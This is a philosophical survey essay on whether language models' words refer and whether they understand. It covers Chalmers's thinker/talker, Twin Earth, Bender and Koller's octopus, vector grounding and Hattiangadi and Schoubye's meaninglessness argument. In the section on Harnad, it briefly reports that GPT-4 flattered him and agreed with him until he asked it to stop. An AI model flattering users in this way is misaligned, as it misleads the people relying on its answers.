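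Treating reference as optional makes it easier to attribute meaning to a being without senses, but it doesn't answer the objection from Harnad and others that ungrounded symbols aren't about anything in the world. Piantadosi and Hill sometimes claim more, for instance that having the right relationships between concepts "allows you to determine the reference". They need an answer to the permutation problem to support that claim, just as Chalmers does. The role of *stamp* could help to pick out stamps only if *letter* and *payment* already referred to something.

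*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the related argument that even inferentialists have to ground meanings in some interaction with the world. One example is pointing at an animal and saying "this is a cat", which connects what people perceive with what they then say and do. A pure thinker can't point at anything, except perhaps its own thoughts.

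## Two identical language users on Earth and Twin Earth

A pure thinker can't point at a cat or be told about one. To see what difference being told would make, Chalmers imagines a pure thinker/talker, a pure thinker that can also understand and produce language. Words reach it in some digital form, or perhaps by "linguistic telepathy", without its seeing, hearing or touching them.

Chalmers thinks a thinker/talker is a better parallel for a language model than a pure thinker is, because a language model receives and produces text, while a pure thinker has no inputs or outputs. The thinker/talker's text input counts as a sense on his broad definition, but it lacks the senses beyond language that critics say language models are missing. Chalmers doesn't say that any language model is a thinker/talker, since a thinker/talker thinks and understands by definition, and people dispute whether language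 models do either. He argues only that such a being is conceivable and that nothing obvious rules it out. If such a being is possible, a lack of senses beyond language can't by itself prevent understanding.

### Learning from other people

If someone sends a thinker/talker the message "I am conscious", it can at least know that it has received those words. After many messages, it can notice patterns and form theories about the world that produces the messages. Whether it can also know that the sender is conscious depends on how testimony works. Some philosophers think a hearer may believe what people say unless she has a reason to doubt it. Others think she needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable. A thinker/talker would find this evidence harder to get, since it can check messages only against other messages. If testimony gives it knowledge, it could learn mathematical results,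 scientific laws and a lot of history.

A thinker/talker could also acquire concepts that a pure thinker can't have. A pure thinker can think of Barack Obama only as whoever fits some description. But Obama's parents gave him a name, people who knew him used it, and reporters wrote it down. A thinker/talker then receives sentences saying that Obama was US president from 2009 and that he is from Hawaii, and starts to use the name to ask questions and draw conclusions. When it thinks that Obama is from Hawaii, Obama himself is one of the causes of the thought, through the people who passed on his name. As Chalmers points out, people get many of their own concepts this way, from conversations or newspapers. A thinker/talker could acquire the concept of water in the same way, through people who have drunk it and swum in it. Kripke's Gödel example suggests that this works even if much of the information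 is wrong.

Getting words from other people may also solve the permutation problem, which left open whether a pure thinker's symbol stood for the Sun or the Earth. A thinker/talker got the word "Sun" from people who had seen the Sun. Perhaps it could also use "cause" and "law" to mean whatever other people mean by them. But it must already understand enough to use a word as others do, and Chalmers gives the being this understanding from the start.

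### The twins

This thought experiment puts one thinker/talker on Earth and a physically identical one on Putnam's Twin Earth. They have to receive the same messages to stay identical, so we suppose that nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet. Each has read that water falls as rain, fills the lakes and boils when heated. This version avoids a small flaw in Putnam's story. His two Oscars can't be exact duplicates because human bodies are mostly water, but a thinker/talker needn't contain any water.

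In Chalmers's view, the thinker/talker on Earth refers to H₂O when it uses the word "water", and its twin refers to XYZ. Suppose XYZ contains no hydrogen, and both guess that "water contains hydrogen". The one on Earth is right and its twin is wrong, although the same thing is going on inside them and neither has ever seen or tasted anything.

Externalism therefore supports the case against language models less than it first seemed to. It doesn't require a thinker to be connected to the environment through its own senses, and in this case the connection is through other people's senses.

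Internalists hold that the twins also share some content, as the two Oscars did. Their concepts have the same primary intension, roughly that of *the liquid that my correspondents call "water"*. This shared content explains why they draw the same conclusions and send the same replies, which the difference between H₂O and XYZ can't explain. A defender of language models can use externalism to explain what the twins refer to and internalism to explain how they reason.

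But the thought experiment assumes that the twins think. If we replaced them with two identical printers, the word "water" would still have a different history on each planet, and neither printer would be thinking about anything.

### Luke and the ants

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) defend a claim about words that doesn't assume language models think. They ask whether the name "Peano" in a model's output refers to the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to him.

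At a picnic, ants crossing the sand leave a trail that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke has said something false, since it was Gödel who proved this, while the ants haven't said anything. Luke's claim is about Peano even though everything he knows about Peano comes from one short, mistaken article. It would still be about Peano even if both Peano and Gödel had been called "Georg Kreisel" in their lifetimes and had only later been given their present names. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to him.

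Critics say that a language model receives only the forms of words, and that form doesn't determine reference. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the forms in its training text have histories. These histories fix what the forms refer to, whether or not the reader knows anything about them. If a model belongs to the community, it is in Luke's position.

Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to know that a language model belongs to our linguistic community. Chatbots converse in fairly ordinary ways, which is some evidence that they belong. A sceptic might say that members must draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", but models are best at connections between words. A sceptic might also say that members must have certain intentions. Luke refers to Peano even though his main belief fits Gödel, so he can't be required to intend "Peano" to pick out whoever fits his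 beliefs. But perhaps he must at least implicitly intend to use the name as his community does. Small children have such intentions without being able to explain them, and ants don't have them. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models do.

They finish with Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would accept that he can refer to Peano. Izzy is nearly a thinker/talker, except that he presumably has to see the screen. His case makes it very plausible that isolation doesn't prevent reference. It helps less in deciding whether models belong to the community, because we assume that a human being has intentions.

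### What a word's history explains

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) draws on work about contrastive explanation to deny that histories generally give words their reference. The history of "water" may explain why it refers to H₂O *rather than* XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything at all. Similarly, the way a driver turned the wheel explains why the car went left rather than right, but not why it was moving. A parrot on Earth that squawks "water" got the word from people who drink H₂O, but few of us would say it refers to H₂O.

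In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) object to the historical account as internalists. They agree that it matters whether a chatbot's words refer, because if "Peano" in a chatbot's biography refers to nobody, the biography's mistakes are false only on some reader's interpretation. But they think the historical account covers at most names and words for natural kinds. On their view, the histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to people's concepts, not to objects, and "here" and "us" depend on a speaker who is somewhere and has someone in mind.

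They add that models don't process words. The software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and such fragments needn't be the kinds of things that have histories of use. This objection seems weak to me in principle, because Luke's phone also turns his message into numbers, and "Peano" still refers to Peano when the message arrives.

Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is that people refer by using words, but the words themselves never refer. They think a word is more like an instruction to the brain systems that handle thinking and planning, and that Luke's text differs from the ants' trail because of what happens in Luke and his reader. To them, a model trained only on ant trails that happened to spell English sentences would obviously have no philosophical significance, however fluent it became. But Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that this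 model's words wouldn't refer, because no ant's "Peano" traces back to Peano.

Internalists, then, don't have to accept that language models mean anything by their words. Chalmers describes content that the twins share, but Baggio and Murphy think current models lack the cognitive systems that give words their meaning. They suggest as a compromise that a model's text can be *about* electrons, in the sense that electrons are its subject matter, even if the model can't refer to them. People could then still check whether its claims are true.

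### Copies and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss a view they call bibliotechnism, on which a language model, like a library or a photocopier, passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or intentions. A photocopy of a book refers to whatever the book refers to, although the photocopier intends nothing. They argue that even a model's new sentences can get their meaning from human text, because the model is causally sensitive to whether text is intelligible. The model's words could then refer even if it isn't part of any speech community.

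New names are harder for this view to explain. Suppose a user gives a model some anonymous letters, and the model attributes three of them to one person, whom it consistently calls "Quillon". Nobody has used the name for this person before, so the model has no earlier reference to copy. The name would be easy to explain if the model had beliefs and intentions, as a librarian does. Lederman and Mahowald point out that some philosophers attribute such states to anything whose behaviour the states explain well, and these philosophers may attribute them to models. A bibliotechnist could answer that "Quillon" refers to the letter-writer only once the user adopts the name. Either way, a theory of borrowed reference is not enough to explain how the name refers.

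### The vector grounding problem

So far the question has been about words, but the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask in *The Vector Grounding Problem* whether a model's internal states are about anything. A language model turns each piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and computes with these vectors. Harnad's question about symbols applies to them too. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding.

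| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and a thing in the world | the concept *dog* and dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a concept and sensory or motor representations | *dog* and an image of a dog |
| Relational | a word and other words | "dog" and "pet" |
| Communicative | two speakers' understanding of what they say | agreeing which dog they mean |
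| Epistemic | a word and stored information | "dog" and a database entry on dogs |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations only to more representations. The same objection applies to Harnad's own solution. If an image of a dog gives the symbol its meaning, we still need to explain what makes the image about dogs.

To separate referential from sensorimotor grounding, they imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person senses and does. Millions of people wear one from birth, and a network learns from the recordings to predict the next few seconds of experience. Its words would have very rich links to sights, sounds and movements. But like a text-only model, it would have learned only from records of how others dealt with the world. If its lack of direct contact with the world doesn't matter,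 the text-only model's shouldn't either, although the recordings carry much more information than text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding, both of which most causal and teleological theorists of content also require. An internal state must carry information about something, and it must have the function of carrying that information because of how the system learned or evolved. They think text can supply the information. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and think about it only because of what others have told them, and a language model likewise gets its information about uranium from what people have written.

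Functions are harder to find, because a model that learns to predict text has the function of getting the next piece of text right, and which text comes next isn't a fact about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore appeal to the later stage of training, in which people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness. If an internal state survives this stage because it helps produce true answers about uranium, it gets the function of carrying information about uranium, and the model can then misrepresent uranium. In a 2026 post about the final version of their paper, they add more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, for example when a model must track positions on a game board to predict legal moves. They also suggest that the resulting content may be "alien" and fail to match any human concept.

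The appeal to ratings faces a version of Fodor's disjunction problem. People reward answers that they *believe* are true. If the raters share a mistake about uranium, training favours the states that repeat it. One could therefore say that the states have the function of matching the raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a state can have a function despite unreliable training, just as an animal's alarm can have the function of detecting predators even if most alarms are false. That is true, but the alarm spread because it sometimes detected a predator, whereas truth affects a rater's approval only through what the rater believes.

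*Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks whether models could succeed just as well without referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Even a complete solution would not establish what Chalmers's critics deny, because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly say, a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding language.

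### An argument that models' words are meaningless

Mandelkern and Linzen left it open whether language models have the intentions that reference may require. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they don't:

1. A model's outputs have literal meanings only if the model has certain intentions.
2. Language models can't have those intentions.
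3. So their outputs are meaningless.

For the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and takes her to mean that kind of bat. Most people would still judge that what she said is false, so her intention decides what "bat" means here, even though the other interpretation is more natural. Intentions also seem to decide who is wearing the glasses and whose they are in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", and whether "Malik is quite tall" compares him with adults or with other five-year-olds.

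In these examples, a speaker's intentions determine which of a word's existing meanings she is using, which leaves open whether unambiguous words need intentions too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that they do, because sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves and could belong to infinitely many languages. In Canada a "boot" is footwear, while in Britain it can also be the storage space of a car, so a speaker's intentions have to determine which conventions she is following. These intentions can be implicit. It is enough that her thought about a flying mammal leads her to say "bat".

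Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful, so the premise can't require that whatever physically produces a sentence has intentions. But a photocopy gets its meaning from an author who intended those very sentences. When a model writes a new sentence, there may be no such author, so the first premise is reasonable for many of its outputs.

### Do models lack the right intentions?

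Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for the second premise. A model's vocabulary consists of frequent strings of characters, which often aren't meaningful units. The model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word means the animal or the equipment. The same kind of network can learn from protein sequences or brain scans, so it gets no indication that its data are language. And a language model learns only to predict text, so any beliefs it has would be about text.

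The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector the model starts with. As the network processes a passage, it adjusts each vector according to the surrounding words, so "bat" in a sentence about caves leads to a different internal state from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. The other reasons prove less than they seem to. Neurons that handle speech work in much the same way as neurons that handle vision, and they carry no label to distinguish them. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, but people have beliefs about other things, such as trains, so what a process selects for doesn't settle what its products think about.

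Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare how a person and a language model answer a question. Someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, and she remembers that the F train stops near the university and says so. A model given the same question calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, chooses partly at random, and repeats. But this describes Sita in terms of her beliefs and the model in terms of its machinery, and a description of Sita's neurons would also leave out the train and the university.

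Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of implicit attitudes allows a fairer comparison. On this account, someone has implicit beliefs about what words mean if she has internal units that correspond to the words and represent what they contribute to the truth of sentences. She has an implicit intention if such a representation explains what she says. Whether a trained network contains anything like this is partly an empirical question, and we can't settle it by describing how the network was trained.

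Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for the second premise partly on the grounds that a model trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to, and so can't intend to refer to them. That is close to the original grounding argument, to which the thinker/talker is supposed to be a counterexample. Someone who believes that models think will also believe that they have attitudes, and so will reject the premise. The overall argument can't change her mind about thought, because it reaches its conclusion about words by first denying that models have the relevant attitudes. It also doesn't apply to the thinker/talker, since a being that thinks and understands language can have intentions.

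### Can a model borrow a reference?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue against "weak deference", the idea that a speaker's word has its usual meaning as long as she got it by interacting with a community that uses it that way. An externalist might use this idea to explain meaning without intentions. Their counterexample comes from Kripke. If he hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to his pet aardvark, he got the name from other people, but he isn't referring to the emperor. Kripke concluded that anyone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same person.

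The aardvark example shows that a new intention can break the chain of reference. It doesn't quite show that keeping the chain intact takes an intention, since people might inherit a reference by default unless they decide otherwise. The parrot is a better example for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because it has made no such decision and still doesn't seem to refer. Reference therefore takes more than contact with a community, though it may take less than an intention.

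The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose an account of reference that doesn't rely on attitudes. On their view, a system can refer to whatever is the dominant source of a body of information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, and if most of a model's information under that name comes from a famous boxer, the model would be referring to the boxer when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could answer that the model keeps separate bodies of information for different Muhammads, but they would have to show that it does.

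### "And" and the AND-gate

Internalists can try to avoid the problem by explaining meaning without reference. For example, if a language model follows the rules of inference for "and", perhaps it means *and* by that word.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare such a model to an AND-gate, a circuit that gives a high voltage only if both of its inputs are high. The gate has the right pattern for *and*, but it could just as well control two lamps. If we let low voltage stand for "true" and high voltage for "false", the same gate computes *or*. A pattern amounts to *and* only if it connects things that are true or false, and they have already argued that a model's outputs are neither.

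This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks all meaning comes from structure, including the structure of a pure thinker's reasoning. But a pure thinker, unlike an AND-gate, judges some things to be true and rejects others, which gives us a reason to read the pattern one way rather than the other. For a language model, the objection again depends on the second premise. A defender could say that the words on either side of "and" refer because of their history, while "and" gets its meaning from its role. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer the externalist and the internalist separately, but a defender could combine the two positions in this way.

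### Why the outputs seem meaningful

People learn a lot from models' outputs, which is surprising if those outputs mean nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this by "ersatz meaning", which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the text. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers that a bat can, you take "bat" to mean the animal because this makes the answer relevant and likely to teach you something. On this account, the chatbot hasn't, strictly speaking, told you anything. Baggio and Murphy worry about this consequence, because readers then have to supply the meaning before anyone can call a chatbot's statement false.

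Hattiangadi and Schoubye think Lederman and Mahowald's copied meanings may be no more than this. If the people who wrote the training text had spoken English\*, a language with English grammar but wildly different meanings, and their text had the same statistics, the model would have learned exactly the same thing. They infer that the model is sensitive only to patterns that happen to go with intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself.

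But people who speak English\* can understand the text in this story, even though its sentences mean something different in their language. The meanings also probably couldn't differ wildly while every pattern stayed the same, since people who used "rain" to mean *sugar* wouldn't write so much about umbrellas. Where the patterns could match, as on Earth and Twin Earth, externalists already expect identical systems to mean different things. English\* is a problem for someone who thinks the model's internal states alone determine what its words refer to, which externalists deny.

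### Referential profiles

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that reference can pass through language but thinks the debate has pictured reference too simply, as a line from one word to one thing. Nobody can look inside another person to check that such a line exists, so we decide that someone is referring to Paris because she can answer questions about it, tell it apart from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and keep to the topic. Rhee uses the term "referential profile" for the whole pattern of descriptions, memories, inferences and uses that supports these abilities.

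People's profiles include what they have seen, felt and remembered. A language model's profiles can include only what other people's experience has left in language, which training turns into numerical relations spread across the network. Rhee takes findings about the insides of models, such as features that correspond to particular entities, as indirect evidence that these profiles are stable and affect what models write. He concludes only that models may have a derivative form of reference, and denies that they refer as people do.

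Profiles help explain the case of the parrot, which can say "water" but can't answer a question about it or accept a correction. They also explain how a model could treat "bat" differently in different conversations without stating which meaning it is using. But profiles can't distinguish the twins. The thinker/talkers on Earth and Twin Earth give the same answers and accept the same corrections, so they have the same internal profiles. To say that one refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ, we still need the history of the word, which Rhee keeps in his account.

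## An octopus that learns a language from messages alone

Chalmers assumes that his thinker/talker understands language from the start. Any understanding a language model has must come from its training, and Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text could supply it. This is probably the critics' strongest argument, because it doesn't depend on a theory of what thoughts are made of.

### The octopus

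In the story, two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate uninhabited islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs joined by an underwater cable, which A and B use to type messages to each other. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything A types. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

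Small talk goes well, because A and B mostly wrote to pass the evenings and any coherent reply will do. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. But B often wrote "Cool idea, great job!" when A mentioned ropes and nails, so O sends that, and A may well be satisfied. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O has nothing useful to say, and A would discover the deception if A survived.

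Bender and Koller say that A supplied all the meaning in O's replies. People who send English sentences usually mean something by them, so A assumed that O's replies were meant that way too.

Bender and Koller support the story by distinguishing two kinds of meaning. An expression's standing meaning is what stays constant across its uses, and a speaker's communicative intent is what she uses it to convey on a particular occasion. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that he wants a hand tucked inside the coat, because the standing meaning of "Napoleon" isn't enough to determine this. Both kinds connect words to something outside language, and Bender and Koller conclude that training data made up only of form, the marks or sounds, don't contain enough information to learn either.

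Bender and Koller also imagine two simpler tests. In the first, engineers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without showing it what a program does when it runs, and then ask it to run one. In the second, they train a model on English text and a large set of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then ask it how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller agree that these tests are "ridiculous", but they chose them because the training leaves out exactly what the tests require.

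Bender and Koller's argument is about linking words to perception, not about lacking senses. In the photograph example, the model has images, and an octopus can see, taste and handle things. O can presumably think about crabs, but it has no link between what it perceives and the words on the cable. If Bender and Koller are right, a system with excellent senses could still fail to learn a language, and a pure thinker could still be possible.

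Bender and Koller think children learning a language need joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. They cite research in which English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Television has pictures as well as speech, so the infants needed something besides seeing things while hearing words. The octopus only eavesdrops until it cuts the cable. After that it could ask A what a coconut is, but in the story it never does.

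In 2019 Bender and Koller typed the bear emergency into a demonstration of GPT-2, an early language model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models converse far better. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which language models passed the Turing test, meaning that judges could not reliably tell them from people. This doesn't refute the octopus argument, which Bender and Koller restrict to systems trained on form alone. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) points out that the most capable models now also learn from people's judgments of their answers, which carry information about whether communication succeeded.

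### A dictionary with no way in

Harnad's learner, who has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, is in a similar position to the octopus. He looks up one string of characters and finds more strings to look up. A small invented dictionary shows why he can't learn what the strings mean this way, and how little help he would need to learn it. The example assumes he already understands linking words such as "from" and "into".

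| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| *rain* | water that falls from a cloud |
| *cloud* | what rain falls from |
| *water* | what rain is made of |
| *ice* | frozen water |
| *frozen* | turned into ice |
| *snow* | frozen rain |
| *sleet* | rain mixed with snow |

Every definition leads in a circle. If someone shows the learner rain, he can work out *cloud* and *water*, but not *ice* or *frozen*, which define each other. If someone also teaches him *frozen* by showing him a frozen puddle, he can work out *ice*, *snow* and *sleet* without seeing them. Learning two of the seven words directly is enough, but one is not, because *rain* and *cloud* form one loop and *ice* and *frozen* form another. For any dictionary, the words he must learn directly are the smallest set that breaks every loop.

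On this view, most of a person's vocabulary can come from other words, as her idea of enriched uranium probably does. A text-only model would lack only a starting set of words whose meanings don't come from other words, but the rest of the vocabulary depends on that set. Lake and Murphy require more, because they want word meanings themselves to be grounded in perception and action. Someone who knew *ice* only by definition would presumably not meet this standard until she could use the definition to recognise or fetch ice.

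A defender of language models could say that the starting set might be structural concepts, such as *cause* and *number*, which may not need the senses. Those concepts could be enough for a dictionary of arithmetic, but for *rain* they would give the learner at most a description of how rain relates to other things.

### Harnad on ChatGPT

In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad applies his argument to ChatGPT in a dialogue with GPT-4. He maintains that it doesn't understand, but he is surprised by how much it can do, which he says nobody can yet explain. GPT-4 readily agrees that it lacks understanding, but this is no evidence either way, since Harnad had to begin by asking it to stop flattering him and agreeing with him.

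His tentative explanation is that some features of language become helpful only in enormous quantities of text. One is that verbal definitions depend on words that people have grounded through their senses. Another, which he calls iconicity, is a resemblance between statements and what they describe. Single words don't have this resemblance, but it may appear at the scale of a language model's training data. The model would then benefit from the senses of the people who wrote that data, without having any of its own.

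Harnad also distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. A system passes T2 if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. To pass T3, it must also deal with the physical world as a person does. Because a program is the same no matter who or what runs it, Searle could run a T2 program by hand without understanding Chinese. He could not become a T3 robot this way, because seeing and grasping depend on physical equipment.

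Harnad also thinks that understanding a sentence feels like something, and that GPT-4 lacks this feeling as well as grounding. He admits that nobody knows why grounding would not be enough without the feeling. The pure thinker Chalmers imagines is conscious of its own reasoning, so it could have the feeling without any grounding in the senses.

### Text as evidence

Chalmers replied to the octopus argument in the slides of his 2023 talk but left the reply out of the published address. He imagines someone who receives a huge body of text by unknown authors in an unknown language, and nothing else. He calls working out what the text means "ultra-radical interpretation", after the radical interpretation that Donald Davidson and David Lewis discussed, in which the interpreter can at least watch the speakers and their surroundings.

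Chalmers grants that text does not entail meaning, but he thinks it can still be evidence of meaning. The same marks could belong to many different languages, so no interpretation is guaranteed to be right. But people wrote what they did because of what their words meant and what the world was like, so a hypothesis about both can explain the text. He compares this to perception. Experience doesn't entail an external world, since one could be dreaming, but an external world explains experience well.

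This reply challenges Bender and Koller's claim that form contains too little information. They are right if they mean that form never proves what a word means, although nothing a child sees or hears proves it either. Their claim is much more doubtful if they mean that form gives no reason to prefer one interpretation to another.

### Stops on a line

Chalmers's example is a large collection of questions and answers about the New York subway. In the one he gives, a traveller at 8th St/NYU who wants to get to City Hall learns that it is three stops downtown. To see what a learner could get from such text, suppose it doesn't know any of the names in the table below or what "nup" and "sil" mean. The other words are in English only to make the table readable.

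| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| From Arl to Bem? | One nup |
| From Bem to Cor? | One nup |
| From Cor to Dov? | One nup |
| From Arl to Cor? | Two nup |
| From Dov to Bem? | Two sil |

One hypothesis explains all five answers. It is that four things stand in a row in the order Arl, Bem, Cor, Dov, and that "nup" goes with steps in one direction and "sil" with steps back. The learner can now answer new questions. The answer for Arl to Dov should be "three nup", and the answer for Cor to Arl should be "two sil".

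Bender and Koller object that an octopus that doesn't know what words mean would have to memorise infinitely many questions and replies. But an octopus that knows the order of the stops on a line doesn't need to memorise the replies to questions of this form. If the line has a hundred stops, it can use their order to answer all 9,900 such questions.

But the five exchanges don't settle what the row consists of. All three interpretations below make every answer correct.

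| Expression | Railway | Lift | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arl, Bem, Cor, Dov | four stations | four floors | Monday to Thursday |
| nup | stops south | floors up | days later |
| sil | stops north | floors down | days earlier |

More text would narrow the choice. Suppose other answers reveal a second row, Eps, Cor, Fid, that crosses the first at Cor. This rules out the calendar, because days don't branch, and an ordinary lift, but roads and railways still fit. The full pattern of lines and interchanges in New York is probably unlike that of any other city. If the learner had unlabelled maps of all the world's railways, it could find the one that matched and work out which dot was City Hall without anyone pointing to it. The photographs in Bender and Koller's example might help in the same way, if the patterns among the things in them matched the patterns among words closely enough.

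Without a map, the learner knows only that some things are arranged like this. It doesn't know what a station looks like, how far apart the stations are, or whether "nup" is north or south. The permutation problem also remains. Chalmers can reply that the reshuffled interpretations explain the text badly, because people have an obvious reason to write about how to get to City Hall but none to write about a contrived relation between unconnected objects. This reply works only if the learner can think about causes and reasons, as an octopus as intelligent as O presumably can.

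O may also have made poor use of the patterns in the text. Bender and Koller suggest that it treats mangos like coconuts and nails like ropes because the words appear in similar places. In a larger body of text, people tie ropes, hammer nails and eat mangos, and some authors explain these things to readers who have never seen them. Bender and Koller say that the quantity of text is irrelevant to their argument, but its variety matters a great deal to what a learner could work out.

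### What a perfect learner could find out

Computer code often contains tests, such as a line asserting that *x* equals 3 just after a line that sets *x* to 3. Programmers expect their assertions to hold, so these lines are clues to what the code does. Bender and Koller concede this, but they count such clues as partial grounding and say a learner would need to know how to read them. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) investigated how much an ideal learner could learn from such clues.

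Their learner can choose any two expressions and any context, ask whether the expressions have the same value in that context, and always get a true answer. It must assign each expression a representation. A separate procedure, which can't ask questions, then has to determine from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in a given context.

If every expression has one value wherever it occurs, the learner can always succeed. To represent "2+6", it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks whether each one equals "2+6", and stops at the first that does. The search must end, because "2+6" itself is on the list. The learner then represents "2+6" by the position of the string it stopped at. Two expressions get the same position only if they have the same value, so "4+4" gets the same position as "2+6" and "3+4" gets a different one. The learner now knows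 which expressions have equal values, but it needn't learn anything about the number eight from a position on a list.

The learner can fail if values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues describe a family of languages that differ only in a secret number, which may be infinite. Each program contains an ordinary number and checks whether that number is smaller than the secret one. Suppose the learner tries 10, 500 and 80,000, and the answer is yes each time. The secret number could be infinite or 80,001. After any finite set of questions, the learner has still not tried some larger numbers, so its representations will give a wrong answer for some language in the family.

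This result is narrow. If the programs contain only numbers below a million, about twenty well-chosen questions are enough, because each can halve the remaining possibilities. The proof also assumes the learner never makes a mistake, which is true of no human speaker. Eyesight would help only if the secret number were written down somewhere. The difficulty comes from having to settle infinitely many cases with finitely many questions, much as in Kripke's puzzle about *plus* and *quus*. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect these to be harder.

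Cheng and Cotterell ask instead how well anyone could recover what a speaker intends from a single utterance. Their analysis starts from this equation, where M is the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The left side is the uncertainty of someone who has only the utterance. The first term on the right is the uncertainty of a listener who also knows the context, and the last term is the reduction due to context. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when it is obvious, so "have chewing gum?" may mean "do you have chewing gum?" Suppose the missing word is "you" three times out of four and "he" otherwise. The uncertainty is then about 0.81 bits, and the context removes all of it if everyone present knows who is meant. Someone who has only the words can't be right more than 75% of the time, however much text they have studied.

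Cheng and Cotterell prove general ceilings of this kind and tested one on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which drop the pronoun. They fed each line to six models and trained a small network to identify the pronoun from the models' internal states. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was about 93%. A simple rule, which copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I", was right 85% of the time. None of the models, three of which had also been trained on images, did much better than the rule.

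The models in this test saw each line by itself. In Cheng and Cotterell's theory, context includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot normally has and the octopus had too. The ceiling therefore limits what any reader, human or model, can learn from one sentence, but not what a learner could get from a library. Some context never gets into writing, though. If A types "it's behind me!", the octopus can't see the bear that someone on the island can see.

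### Translation without a bilingual

Chalmers also considers ultra-radical translation, in which a translator must translate text from an unknown language into her own with no other help. He says language models can already do this between human languages if they have enough text in each, even without any translations between them, but he cites no study in his slides.

In 2018 Guillaume Lample and colleagues published an early system that learned to translate using separate texts in two languages, without paired sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they also suggested that accurate translation may not require understanding either language, in which case there would be no contradiction.

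A more recent experiment tests how much structure different models find in text. An embedding model converts a passage into a single vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. Vectors from different models usually can't be compared directly. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a system that learns to convert one model's vectors into another's without being trained on both models' vectors for the same passage.

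It does this by passing both kinds of vector through a shared intermediate space. During training, one network learns to distinguish converted vectors from real ones, while vec2vec learns to produce vectors that the network classifies as real. A converter could still produce realistic vectors for the wrong passages, so Jha and colleagues also require that a vector converted to the other kind and back ends up where it started, and that passages whose vectors were close together stay close together.

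They trained each converter on vectors for a million passages from each of two models, using different passages for each model. They then tested it on new passages from the same source, a collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. For each converted vector, they checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. Five models gave twenty combinations. In fourteen of them, the nearest candidate was almost never right without conversion, but was right between 82% and 100% of the time with it. The other six are weak evidence that conversion works, because the vectors already matched almost perfectly without it.

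Most of the converters did almost as well on tweets, which they had not seen in training, but many did far worse on hospital records. One combination dropped from 84% to 1%, and another from 95% to 8%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

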